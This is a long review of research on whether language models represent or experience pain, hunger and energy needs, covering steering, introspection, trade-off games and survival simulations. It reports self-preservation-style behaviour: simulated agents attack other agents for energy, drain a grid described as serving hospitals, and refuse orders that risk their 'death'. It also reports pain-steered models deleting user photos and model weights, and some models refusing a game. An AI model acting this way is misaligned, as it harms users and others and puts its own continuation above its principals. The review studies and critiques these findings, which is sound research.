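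How similar the pain direction is to fear depends on how the researchers calculate it. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Under the original calculation, pain had a cosine of 0.12 with fear, 0.21 with other negative emotions, and 0.38 with sadness, its closest neighbour. But that calculation subtracts an average that includes fear and anger sentences, which removes much of what those emotions share with pain. When the researchers compared every state with neutral sentences instead, the cosines rose to 0.58 for fear and 0.77 for other negative emotions. So pain overlaps a good deal with other bad states in these models, but part of it is distinct.

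When the researchers steered the models with the direction, the models wrote little about bodies. The prompts described neutral events, such as putting receipts in a drawer, and ended with "I feel:". At low doses, models wrote that they felt trapped or suffocated. At higher doses, they wrote that they were worthless, unloved or a failure, and at the highest they mostly produced repetition or nonsense. The researchers also built a direction from sentences that followed a fixed template. It matched more physical words in the models' vocabulary, such as "burning" and "excruciating", but steering with it mostly produced the same kind of writing. Whatever the direction represents, it has more to do with shame and despair than with physical pain. A direction for hunger built in the same broad way might also be closer to longing than to the sensation of an empty stomach.

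### Whose pain the direction tracks

Tagliabue and colleagues argue that the direction represents harm to the model itself. They wrote 420 short conversations and measured how active the direction was just before the model replied. On a scale where the average conversation scores 0, conversations in which the user mistreated the model scored 0.43, neutral ones scored −0.35, and those in which the user was suffering scored −0.60. Conversations in which the user had a migraine, a broken arm or a kidney stone scored lowest, at −1.43. The directions for fear and negative emotion were instead more active when the user was suffering than when the user mistreated the model.

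The researchers checked whether the conversations' vocabulary could explain this. Fixed word lists separated pain sentences from the others fairly well, but they did not reproduce the large gap between harm to the model and harm to the user. The direction also became less active when the researchers changed insults so that users aimed them at themselves, for example by replacing "You're an idiot" with "I'm an idiot".

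A developer using the name maxvision disagreed and released a version of a small Qwen model with the direction removed. The developer argued that the direction represents pain as a topic, regardless of who is in pain. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) tested this claim on three other models. A direction built from sentences about someone else's pain had a cosine similarity of 0.63 to 0.73 with the one built from first-person sentences, so the two have much in common. But first-person pain scored about twice as high as third-person pain, and the change of pronoun explained only a small part of the difference.

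Ferrara also presented the same 20 insults and threats as aimed at the model, as about to be said to a coworker, and as said to the user by their partner. The original method takes the direction from a late layer, where harm to the model registered clearly, but less than harm to the coworker or the user. He then rebuilt the direction at every layer. Harm to the model scored highest in 15 of 64 layers in the largest model, and in 6 of 28 and 3 of 32 in the other two models, mostly in early or middle layers.

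So the direction carries information about whose pain it is, contrary to the topic account, but it doesn't consistently respond more strongly to harm to the model. Tagliabue and colleagues measured it just before the model spoke, and they acknowledge that it might therefore represent the pain of whoever speaks next. That would fit what Sofroniew and colleagues found for emotions. A direction learned from people writing "I" would respond to the current speaker, which at that moment is the model.

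### What steering towards pain makes a model do

Tagliabue and colleagues modelled an experiment on studies in which animals in pain give themselves painkillers. Three Qwen models chose between two buttons while the researchers steered them towards pain. The models chose to delete the user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51 to 94 per cent of trials, depending on the model and the buttons, compared with 0 to 5 per cent without steering. They did so even when the button came with no promise of relief. The researchers conclude that steering towards pain mainly disrupts the models' usual avoidance of harm and does not give them a motive to escape the state.

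Ferrara's version of the task supports this conclusion. In one pair of buttons, one offered relief that harmed no one and the other offered nothing. If the direction worked like a drive, steering towards pain should have made the models choose relief more often. The smaller Qwen model chose relief in about 74 per cent of trials with or without steering, while the larger one's rate fell from 64 to 34 per cent when steered.

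The pain direction did have a specific effect on harmful choices. When the alternative was to turn on a desk lamp, the larger model deleted the user's photos in 80 to 83 per cent of trials under the pain direction and in 16 to 29 per cent under the sadness direction. But when the alternative was a switch connected to nothing, the sadness direction often led to nearly as many harmful choices. In the trials that promised relief, the model's choice also depended heavily on the order of the buttons, which it should not do if the model wanted relief. Without the original study's extra training, the larger model, steered towards pain, deleted the user's files in 67 per cent of trials when the delete button came first and in 9 per cent when it came second.

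### Asking the model what changed

Ferrara tested whether models can report a direction that changes what they do, using Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models. He also tested the Qwen models with an add-on from the original pain study that trains them not to deny having feelings, which made five versions. While a model read a neutral task and wrote its answer, he added the direction for pain, sadness or fear, or a random direction. He then asked the model whether anything had changed and had it choose among pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotional content, and nothing.

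A correct answer alone would not show that the model had detected its state, because steering also changes what the model writes. One steered answer offered to "help pinpoint where I am stupid". Anyone reading that sentence, including the model, could guess that something painful was going on. Ferrara therefore asked the same question again after removing the steering direction but leaving the altered answer in place. If the model names pain equally often in both cases, its report depends on the words rather than the state.

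This text-only control makes some results less impressive. Llama, steered towards the ocean, correctly chose "ocean" over another topic in 88 to 97 per cent of trials at the higher doses. It did just as well in the text-only control, because its steered answers talked about the sea. Likewise, a model that reports feeling hungry just after writing about bread may only be summarising what it wrote.

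The models almost never named pain. The smaller models named it in only one of the 36 combinations of model, question wording and dose. In that one, Llama named pain in 4 of 120 trials, and in 3 of the same 120 from the text alone. The larger Qwen model never named it in 2,880 trials. In another experiment, Ferrara kept the direction active while the model read the question and answered. At about the dose used in the original study, one version named pain in 1.9 per cent of trials and the other four never did.

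At a higher steering dose, Llama's answers named pain in 38 per cent of trials. But when Ferrara asked the same steered model about the emotional tone of a neutral passage, the answer was also "pain" 38 per cent of the time. The steering was affecting any answer about emotion, including answers about someone else's text.

A probe applied to the models' activity just before they answered could tell pain from sadness with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy, compared with 58 to 77 per cent from the text alone. This accuracy is less surprising because the researcher had just added the pattern that the probe was looking for, but it does show that the pattern had not faded before the models answered.

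The models could have answered that something unspecified had changed, but they almost never did so more often with the pain direction than from the text alone. A wrong label can't explain this result. The "pain" label may still be wrong, since the direction makes models write about being worthless, and at the higher dose many of the Qwen models' answers under it read more like sadness.

Ferrara also trained models to report the state, using conversations whose text was identical whichever direction he added. The trained models named the right direction every time on new tasks, but this ability hardly extended to states they hadn't been trained on. When a Qwen model trained on pain and five other directions was steered towards sadness, it reported pain in every trial. It had learned names for particular patterns, and gave an unfamiliar pattern the name of the most similar one from its training.

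These results come from two families of fairly small models. Ferrara notes Jack Lindsey's 2025 finding that larger commercial models can sometimes detect and name a concept that researchers have added to their activity, so larger models might do better with pain too.

### Training a model to report on its own processing

*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) studies states for which a report can be checked as right or wrong. Proprioception is people's sense of where their limbs are without looking, and an observer can check whether they are right. Many language models are "mixture of experts" models, in which each layer has many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A researcher can also check which experts the model used, although the text does not show this.

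Geiping trained several open models to answer questions such as which expert in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". The right answers change as training alters the model, so he took each answer from the same calculation he was using to train the model. He also gave less weight to questions the model could answer by memorising which expert usually handles a given word.

His main model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, has 32 experts per layer, so a random guess would be right about 3 per cent of the time. After training on this one question, the model was right 70.5 per cent of the time. The table compares its results after training on groups of four related questions with the results of always giving the most common answer for the given word.

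| Question about a word in the conversation | Most common answer | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Which expert ranked highest? | 19.0% | 62.8% |
| Which expert came in a given lower place? | 8.6% | 26.5% |
| How much of the weight went to the top expert? | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| What was the strongest prediction that did not come next? | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| How uncertain was the prediction? | 21.8% | 53.8% |
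| At which layer did the prediction settle? | 40.2% | 42.1% |

The model therefore learned to report some facts about its processing well and others hardly at all. It might sometimes work out which expert it would normally use without detecting which one it did use. In one test, two experts were almost tied, and tiny rounding differences decided between them. The model could usually name one of the two, but could only guess which one was used. In another test, Geiping forced some layers to use different experts. Models that had completed both stages of training still named the expert used more often than chance, except when he replaced the top expert with a random one. This suggests their reports depend at least partly on which expert was used.

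Training also made the models somewhat less likely to claim human attributes, such as being able to scratch someone's head. Geiping did not train them to report hunger or pain. He calls the sensing of such states interoception, and argues that a language model has no external signal that could be used to check a report of them. A report of which expert the model used can be checked against a record, but no such record exists for hunger. Geiping allows that "interoception" might suit systems that receive outside signals about how well they are doing.

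### Representing a state, being in it and reporting it

These measurements can support the claim that a model has the concept of a state. Piantadosi and Hill argued that researchers should look at how a model's internal states relate to one another, and the arrangement of emotion directions is evidence of this kind. In the Tylenol test, the model's activity followed the danger even though the user sounded happy, which would be hard to get from a list of related words. An agent needs the same ability to recognize danger when a user who takes insulin says they skipped lunch and feel fine.

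Measurements inside a model are much weaker evidence that it is in a state than that it represents the state. If Claude were writing about a starving sailor, a direction for hunger would presumably be active, but that wouldn't mean Claude was starving. A state of the model's own would have to do more, such as last beyond the current sentence and lead the model to correct whatever was wrong. The emotion directions don't appear to last in this way, and steering towards pain did not make models seek relief. On the action theory of desire, steering that changes a model's preferences changes something relevant to what it wants. But on that theory a desire requires a stable disposition to pursue something, and a choice that reverses when the buttons change places is poor evidence of one.

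The best candidate for a state of the model's own may be a signal more general than a drive such as hunger. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes models trained by reward and punishment in a maze with no emotional content. The direction in the models' activations that distinguished punished attempts also aligned with negative emotions, and steering with it on unrelated tasks made models describe themselves negatively. The researchers interpret it as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals. Hunger also reflects how an animal is doing, but it concerns one need and pushes the animal towards food.

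Reporting a state is a separate ability from representing it. Ferrara's larger Qwen model, without the add-on, reported no change all 17,640 times, including after he had steered it. A model's statement that it feels nothing is therefore no better evidence than its statement that it is tired. Either could count as evidence only if researchers showed that it changes with the state while the input text stays the same.

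### Looking for hunger, fatigue or craving

None of these studies isolated a direction for hunger, fatigue or craving. Sofroniew and colleagues presume that models represent hunger and fatigue, since people write about them so often. They studied emotions instead because assistants seldom express bodily states outside role-play. Tagliabue and colleagues built a direction for painless bodily sensations, but only as a comparison for pain.

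The same method could be used for hunger. The comparison sentences would need to cover thirst, nausea, sadness, longing for something other than food, and people who have not eaten but have no appetite. Researchers could then vary only the hours since a user's last meal, as in the behavioural test suggested earlier, and check whether the hunger direction becomes more active as they increase. It should become less active if the user mentions a stomach bug.

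If the direction represents hunger accurately, steering a model with it should change the model's predictions about people's food choices more clearly than its predictions about their patience or generosity, in line with March and colleagues' results. To test whether the direction also acts as a drive, researchers could offer the steered model a harmless way to end the state and see whether it chooses that option more often than an unsteered model does, regardless of the order in which the options appear.

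## Experiments in which models are told they are hungry, hurt or short of energy

Tagliabue and colleagues changed a model's calculations directly by adding a pain direction to its activity. Other researchers change only the prompt, so the only sign of a need is the text describing it. They tell a model that a choice will hurt, or that it has 20 units of energy left, and record what it does.

A model may avoid the painful choice or look for energy because it has worked out that the rules favour doing so. It may also be playing a character, since its training text contains many hurt and starving people who act in predictable ways. Or a single word such as "pain" or "die" may make it cautious regardless of the rest of the prompt. None of these explanations involves anything like an animal's drive. Researchers can partly separate them by changing one part of the prompt at a time.

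### Points against pain

Some animals put up with an uncomfortable temperature to get tastier food. Biologists treat such trade-offs as some evidence, though not conclusive, that animals feel pleasure and pain. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a text game. The model picks 1, 2 or 3, receives that many points, and is told to get as many points as possible. With no other conditions, all nine models in the study picked 3 every time.

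The researchers then added a penalty. In one version, picking 3 also brought "a momentary feeling of pain", rated from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. Another version used eight phrases, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", instead of the 1 to 10 ratings. In the pleasure versions, picking 2 brought a moment of pleasure, so the model had to give up a point to get it. Each model played 50 times at each intensity.

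Keeling and colleagues looked for a threshold at which most of a model's answers switched away from 3. They fitted the equation

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*r*,

where *r* is the intensity of the pain or pleasure and *p* is the probability that the model picks 3. If *β*₁ is negative, the model picks 3 less often as the intensity rises, and *p* falls to one half at *r* = −*β*₀/*β*₁. For GPT-4o, each extra point of pain multiplied the odds of picking 3 by 0.2. If the odds were ten to one at some level, they would be two to one at the next level and below even at the one after.

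| Model | Pain, in numbers | Pain, in words | Pleasure, in numbers | Pleasure, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | Switched | Switched | Switched | Switched |
| GPT-4o | Switched | Changed gradually | Switched | Switched |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Switched | Switched | Kept to points | Kept to points |
| GPT-4o mini | Mostly avoided pain | Avoided pain | Changed gradually | Switched |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Changed gradually | Kept to points | Changed gradually | Mostly kept to points |
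| Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 | Avoided pain | Avoided pain | Kept to points | Kept to points |

The table leaves out Claude 3 Opus, which refused to play at some intensities, and the small Llama 3.1 8B, which often picked 1, although 1 is never the best choice.

The switches suggest that some models represent how strongly pain or pleasure of a given intensity motivates people. An agent needs something similar to judge whether a user's hunger matters more than a meeting. Models that avoided pain at every level, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, which gave up a point to avoid even the mildest pain, provide no such evidence. Keeling and colleagues suspect that safety training caused this avoidance, because developers train models not to encourage harm. Claude 3 Opus refused all 50 games that offered "extremely intense" pleasure, and it linked the offer to addiction in some of its refusals. Safety training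 could hide a model's finer sense of how much pain matters.

Wording affected some results. Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but accepted "excruciating" pain, and it gave up points more often for "extremely mild" pleasure than for "mild" pleasure. It may have been responding more to the word "extremely" than to the meaning of the whole phrase.

Reasoning about the rules could also make a model switch. The prompt sets the goal of maximising points and then introduces the pain with "However", so a reader might reasonably conclude that its writer wants the pain taken into account. Someone playing on paper would know that no pain was coming and could safely take the three points, whereas an animal in the cold is actually cold. Keeling and colleagues accept that the models may represent how pain motivates people without being motivated by it themselves, and may use that knowledge only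 to imitate people. They conclude that their results don't make language models plausible candidates for sentience but do justify further investigation.

A useful control would give the penalty a meaningless name, such as "a momentary blick" of 7 on a scale where 10 is the greatest blick imaginable. A model that gives up a point because the prompt seems to call for it should still do so, while one that relies on what people have written about pain should mostly keep picking 3, since nobody has written about blicks. The study's own control, which removed the penalty altogether, shows that the models could play the game but not which part of the penalty affected them.

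These early results come from models that are now old. A follow-up, *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025), kept the game but replaced pain and pleasure with things that could happen to an AI system: less computing power, restricted abilities, more human oversight, shutdown, deletion, or free time to use as it pleased. It also included an intensity of zero, which keeps the threatening words in the prompt but removes the threat, so a model that still avoids the option is responding to the words.

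Intensity had a statistically significant effect on choices in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence. According to the study's abstract, only 5 combinations showed what the researchers regarded as a coherent preference, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. A model with a general tendency to protect itself should have shown coherent preferences more often. But the scales were also strange, since people have written a great deal about how bad a pain of 7 out of 10 is and almost nothing about oversight of 7 out of 10. One would expect these weak results if the models' earlier trade-offs relied on what people write about pain.

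In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) examined the internal activity of the model Gemma 2 9B as it played the original game. The model almost never chose the painful option, whether the pain was slight or severe. A probe distinguished pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly from the earliest layers, but a simple count of the words in the prompt also separated them fairly well. Steering the model along the difference between its activity on pain and pleasure prompts shifted its choice between 2 and 3. However, these prompts always paired pain with 3 and pleasure with 2, so the direction may partly represent which number the prompt singled out.

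### Worlds in which energy runs out

A penalty in a one-turn game has no later effects, unlike a missed meal, which leaves an animal worse off the next day. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave agents an energy supply that ran down over time. They based their world on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple programs gather food on a grid. Moving one square uses 2 units of energy and staying put uses 1. An agent that steps onto an energy source gains 50 units, and one whose energy drops below zero dies. At each step, the software gives the model its current energy, the positions of nearby objects and a few notes from its last three steps.

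The researchers did not instruct the agents to survive. But they wrote in the rules that an agent without energy will "die", reported how many steps the agent had "survived", and asked for its "thoughts and feelings". Most people given these rules would assume the aim was to stay alive, so the experiment shows what models do when a prompt implies this goal without stating it.

The agents foraged competently when alone. GPT-4.1 collected nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps. Every model collected two to three times as much when the software listed objects' coordinates as when it drew the objects on a map made of text characters. The agents needed the same amount of energy in both cases, so their success depended heavily on how the software described the food.

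The agents also did things that helped neither themselves nor a user. Agents running on GPT-4o mini reproduced without being told to, usually soon after reaching the 150 units required. In a larger group, GPT-4o agents often shared energy and occasionally attacked one another, while GPT-4.1 mini agents reproduced often and shared little. The prompt listed only a few actions, including reproducing, sharing and attacking, so some of this behaviour may come from models trying out the options.

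Masumori and Ikegami then ran a harsher test, in which they put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. An agent could kill the other and take its energy, or give away some of its own. In a separate test, they told a single agent to fetch treasure to the north, either by a safe route or through poison, and warned it that stepping on the poison meant it would "die soon". The table shows how often the agents did each of these things.

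| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Followed the treasure order, safe route | Followed it through poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% | 33% |
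| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

All these rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each comes from only six trials. GPT-4o's attack rate would then have fallen from five trials in six to one in six when the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8 per cent of the time. (For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper's text and its table disagree about which prompt led to the attacks.)

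It seems more likely that GPT-4o's earlier attacks did not reflect a genuine survival instinct, although Masumori and Ikegami suggest that they did and that this is why it attacked less in the game. The extra sentence did not change the energy levels, the energy that actions used or the threat of death, so a drive that responds to a shortage should have persisted. A character the model was playing, however, can change with the story. If the drop in attacks is real, it also counts against a desire to survive under the action theory, which requires a disposition that holds across different circumstances.

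The agents' writing also resembles fiction. One announced, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." In *TerraLingua* (2026), another simulated world with limited energy and mortal agents, an agent running on GPT-5.1 wrote, "The grid forgets; artifacts remember." People have written many stories about robots that talk this way, so the models may have been playing characters, though these lines don't prove it.

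The agents that refused to cross the poison may have doubted that they would live long enough to reach the treasure, so their refusal need not mean that they cared about their own survival. Even the models that always obeyed moved only about 7 squares north through the poison, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route, possibly because the poison killed them on the way. A better test would guarantee that the agent could deliver the treasure before dying. Refusing would then deprive the user of the treasure, and doubts about success could no longer explain the refusal.

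Masumori and Ikegami tested one part of the wording. In preliminary trials, replacing "attack and kill" with "attack" made little difference. But they kept the words "energy" and "die", which do more to suggest a story about survival. A neutral version could give each agent a counter and remove from the grid any agent whose counter fell below zero. If the agents still hoarded points and took them from one another, they would probably be reasoning about the rules. If they stopped, the talk of death would be the more likely cause of the original behavior.

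### A line about guilt and a price on thinking

The Sugarscape study used a number to represent a bodily need. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) also uses sentences describing feelings. Four agents running on the same model have to last 13 turns, and each loses one unit of power per turn. They can draw from a small shared battery or tap a power grid for 10 units. The prompt describes tapping the grid as taking electricity from hospitals and homes. Unlike the Sugarscape agents, these agents are explicitly told to survive.

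The agents' need for power only partly explains how often they tapped the grid. Each agent needs 12.5 units to last the whole simulation. In the hardest version, the agents start with 10 units each and can all survive by taking 2.5 each from the battery. In the easiest version, they start with 30, so they never need more. Yet agents running on Qwen 2.5 72B tapped the grid about 20 times per simulation in the easiest version, compared with about 31 times in the hardest. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid, even when they were running out of power.

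The researchers then gave agents on two of the worst-behaved models a simulated hormone. A program, not the model, calculates the level of "cortisol" with the formula

*C*ₜ₊₁ = max(0, *C*ₜ − 1) + 10 × *tap*ₜ,

where *tap*ₜ is 1 if the agent tapped the grid on that turn and 0 otherwise, and the program caps the level at 10. While the level is above a threshold, the program adds this line to the prompt: "High Cortisol: I feel a strong sense of guilt." The next sentence gives the agent an impulse to put its mistake right. Sharing power or meeting the other agents raises a second number, "endorphin", which triggers a line about satisfaction.

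With both hormones, Qwen's taps per 100 turns in the hardest version fell from 60 to 13. Some agents apologised or gave power away. But the line about guilt includes an impulse to make amends, so an agent that makes amends may just be following an instruction written in the first person.

Mohammadi and Yavari compared the hormones with simply telling the agents, in their initial instructions, that tapping the grid would make them feel guilty. They also tested a version that stored each episode of guilt in the agent's memory. The table shows the average number of taps per simulation.

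| Starting power | Model | Guilt in the instructions | Hormone lines | Hormone lines and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| High | Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Medium | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Medium | Qwen 2.5 72B | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Low | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Low | Qwen 2.5 72B | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |

Mohammadi and Yavari conclude that the hormones work far better than instructions alone. Without the added memory, that is true in only one of the six comparisons, the one testing Qwen with low power. In the other five, the instructions worked about as well as the hormones or better. The memory made a more consistent difference, perhaps because it kept a reminder of the rule in the prompt for longer.

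The comparison shows that timing can matter. Some agents that knew about the guilt in advance planned to tap the grid first and make up for it later. Agents can't plan this way if the line appears only after the act. But any well-timed reminder might have the same effect, and the comparison did not include one without the language of feeling. The program could instead report "Variable C is high: the last action broke a rule" at the same moments. If tapping fell just as much, the words "cortisol" and "guilt" would have contributed nothing to the effect.

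Energy in these worlds is a number that the researchers made up. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), it depends on something the model really does, which is produce tokens. Each time an agent writes, including when it reasons before answering, it pays

*C* = 0.015 × *T* × √*S*,

where *T* is the number of tokens and *S* is the model's size in billions of weights. A thousand tokens cost a model of size 4 about 30 units and a model of size 9 about 45. Agents earn energy by answering exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units. An agent that runs out stops until another agent donates some. The prompt gives staying active as the agents' main motive.

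The researchers ran the world with five small models and changed the rest of the goal. When the goal was to maximise their own energy, the agents never donated. When it was to maximise the group's total energy, Gemma4-E4B spent 29 per cent of its turns donating and ran out of energy in two of the five runs. The rules and starting conditions were the same for both goals, so changing the instructions was enough to make agents sometimes give away energy they needed.

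The donations don't seem well reasoned under the rules either. Most went to the two largest models, which earned less than half the energy they used, so reviving them would tend to reduce the group's total. The donors may have expected better results, or not worked out how wasteful those models were. But they may also have been imitating stories, in which characters often revive a fallen teammate by giving up something of their own. When the researchers stopped deducting extra energy from larger models, no model ran out of energy or donated any.

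The largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, was told that thinking used energy, but with the goal of maximising its own energy it still lasted only about 5 of the 30 rounds on average. The study has no condition in which tokens use no energy, so it is unclear whether the deduction made any of the models think less, as a tired person tends to cut back on effort. Hansen and colleagues also warn that different wording could change the results considerably.

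### Simulated hunger in daily life

Some researchers give agents numerical levels of hunger and fatigue to make simulated people more realistic, as in Humanoid Agents (2023) and the desire-driven agent D2A (2024). *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design* (Yan, Piao and colleagues, 2025) describes every step from such a number to the agent's action.

At the start, a language model reads the simulated person's name, age and state of health, along with the time and the weather. It then estimates their hunger and fatigue on a scale from 0 to 1, for example hunger 0.4 and fatigue 0.2. After that, each bodily need follows the formula

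*N*ₜ = min(*N*ₘₐₓ, *N*ₜ₋₁ + *I*ₜ − *S*ₜ₋₁),

where *I*ₜ is the natural increase since the last step and *S*ₜ₋₁ is the amount that the person's last action satisfied. If hunger starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.1 an hour, it will reach 0.6 after two hours without food.

The prompts also include instructions for the model to revise the numbers based on recent events. One prompt's sample answer includes the explanation "physical activity reduced fatigue", although in people exertion usually increases fatigue, at least at first. A person who wrongly decides that a run has rested them will still have tired legs, but nothing in the system would correct such a mistake, because the simulated person is exactly as tired as the number indicates.

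When a need becomes active, the model receives a description of it and suggests actions, such as cooking at home, ordering delivery or going to a restaurant. It then scores each action from 0 to 1 for how much the person likes it, how much other people would approve, and how easy it is. In the sample answer, cooking scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and delivery scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. If the three scores count equally, cooking averages 0.8 and delivery 0.67.

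The formula that combines these scores has no term for hunger, so hunger can affect the choice only if the model takes it into account when scoring the actions. Someone who is starving might well choose whatever arrives soonest, and March and colleagues found that hungry people shift towards tastier food. But a simulated person with a hunger of 0.9 could still walk to the shop, buy ingredients and cook, just as they would at 0.4.

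Yan and colleagues judged how lifelike the agents were by comparing their behaviour with a week of location records from 159 people in Beijing. They compared how widely people travelled, how many places they visited each day, how many intentions they formed, and how consistent those intentions were. On the first measure, the full system's error was 0.023, compared with 0.371 for a version without needs. The full system also did better on the other three.

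This is good evidence that the part of the system that handles needs makes the agents move more realistically. But that part covers safety and social needs as well as hunger and fatigue, and the researchers removed all of it at once. Act2Loc, an existing method for generating realistic routes, did almost as well on distance (0.024) and on places visited, but much worse on the consistency of intentions. A system can therefore reproduce people's movements without representing the reasons for them.

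Renaming the needs would also help explain the improvement here. The researchers could replace "hunger" with "need A", keep the same formula, and tell the model which actions reduce it. If the agents' routes stayed just as realistic, the improvement would come from a number that rises until the agent acts to reduce it. If the routes became less realistic, the model must have been adding something it had learned about hunger, such as that people seldom want a full dinner at ten in the morning. Location records could not settle how well the model understood hunger, though, because a starving person and someone who is only meeting a friend can walk into the same restaurant at noon.

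## What a sentence about hunger leaves out

A simulated person's hunger level of 0.6 is a number in a prompt, and it affects the person's behavior only because the language model has learned what hungry people do. An animal's hunger also depends on measurable quantities, such as how much fat it carries. But in the animal, those quantities change how rewarding food is, what the animal learns from eating and, eventually, whether it lives. A mathematical model of drive separates these effects from the number itself, which makes it easier to see which of them a sentence such as "you are hungry" leaves out.

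### A formula for drive

Each regulated quantity in the body, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a set point, the level at which the body works best. Theories of homeostasis describe how the body corrects a departure from the set point, but not how a hungry animal learns where to find food. Reinforcement learning theory explains how animals and programs learn to repeat whatever earned them a reward, but researchers usually have to stipulate what counts as a reward. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) joins the two theories by defining reward as a fall in drive.

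Let *s*ᵢ be the set point of the body's *i*th quantity and *h*ᵢ its present level. The drive is

*D*(*H*) = (Σᵢ |*s*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ|^*n*)^(1/*m*),

where *H* stands for all the present levels together. The reward from a meal is

*r* = *D*(before) − *D*(after).

Drive is the straight-line distance from the set point when *n* and *m* are both 2, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) note in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. Keramati and Gutkin set *n* > *m* > 1 so that drive grows faster than the shortage.

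Suppose energy is the only quantity and its set point is 100. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 3, chosen here for illustration, drive is the distance between the energy level and 100, raised to the power 4/3. The table shows the effect of a meal worth 20 units.

| Level before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 136.8 | 54.3 | 82.5 |
| 80 | 54.3 | 0 | 54.3 |
| 90 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 0 |
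| 100 | 0 | 54.3 | −54.3 |

The meal is worth about 50% more at 60 than at 80, and at 100 it becomes a punishment. Other needs also affect its value. If an animal at 60 is also 40 units short of water, the same meal is worth only about 33, because it reduces the overall drive less. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which hunger suppressed animals' sexual behaviour. The formula also gives a certain meal a higher value than a gamble with the same average size. At 60, a certain meal of 20 units is worth 82.5, whereas an even chance of 40 units or nothing is worth only 68.4 on average.

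An agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body stable, provided that it discounts the future, which means counting each later step for less by a factor *γ* below 1. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, for any course of action that ends at the set point,

total reward = *D*₀ − (1 − *γ*) × total drive,

where *D*₀ is the starting drive and both totals are discounted. The starting drive is fixed, so the agent can earn more only by keeping its later drive low. Without discounting, the total reward would be *D*₀ whatever happened along the way. An animal could then starve for weeks without penalty as long as it ended up well fed.

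The evidence for the formula comes mostly from simulations of older animal experiments, and Keramati and Gutkin could choose *n* and *m* to match the results. The theory also covers only rewards tied to a regulated quantity. Keramati and Gutkin leave social rewards for future work, so the formula doesn't explain why someone wants a friend to recover. Matthen's examples of people who get hungry because it is lunchtime are less of a problem, since an agent can learn to eat before a shortage arrives. Although the formula simplifies hunger, it still shows how little a state description contains. "Your energy is 60 out of 100" gives the level and perhaps the set point, but it doesn't make food more rewarding or cause the agent to learn when the level rises.

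### Detail, timing and persistence

The word "hungry" covers many sensations, including a hollow stomach, shaky hands, a headache and a growing interest in food. More text can restore much of this detail, but only what people notice and write down. A live sensor feed adds a different kind of detail. Kaduk and colleagues found that mood was more closely linked to the hunger people noticed than to their glucose levels, so a glucose sensor could record every small change without showing how hungry its wearer felt.

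Models may also lose detail when they themselves describe feelings. Abe and colleagues had models name the three strongest emotions that each picture evoked. Over repeated attempts, the models kept naming the same few, such as relief and calmness, while people's answers covered a wider range. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because the human answers came from hundreds of people.

A sentence also describes a single moment, whereas Kadambi and colleagues stress that signals from the organs reach the nervous system constantly. Software could restore most of this continuity by including a new reading in each call to the model. Because energy stores change slowly, a reading every few minutes would miss little, though it could miss a pang that lasted a few seconds.

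Hunger usually returns if a person ignores it, but a written description of an agent's state may have little influence after twenty later messages about invoices. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, telling GPT-4o agents that they were in a game may have stopped most of their attacks, although their energy levels were the same. Repeating the description should help. Mohammadi and Yavari's agents broke the rule less often when the program also stored their episodes of guilt in memory. Training could help further by rewarding a model for responding to a low reading whatever else the input contains.

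### Value, learning and consequences

In the formula, a falling energy level automatically makes a sandwich more rewarding. March and colleagues found that hunger also draws people's eyes to tasty food. A description of a model's state has such effects only if training or an instruction has prepared the model for them, and a sensor feed wouldn't change this.

Training an agent on the variable could restore the effect on value, if the reward depends on the variable's current level. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which an agent given a simple reward for capturing food did not learn to regulate itself. An agent that earns the same reward for every meal has no reason to stop eating when it is full.

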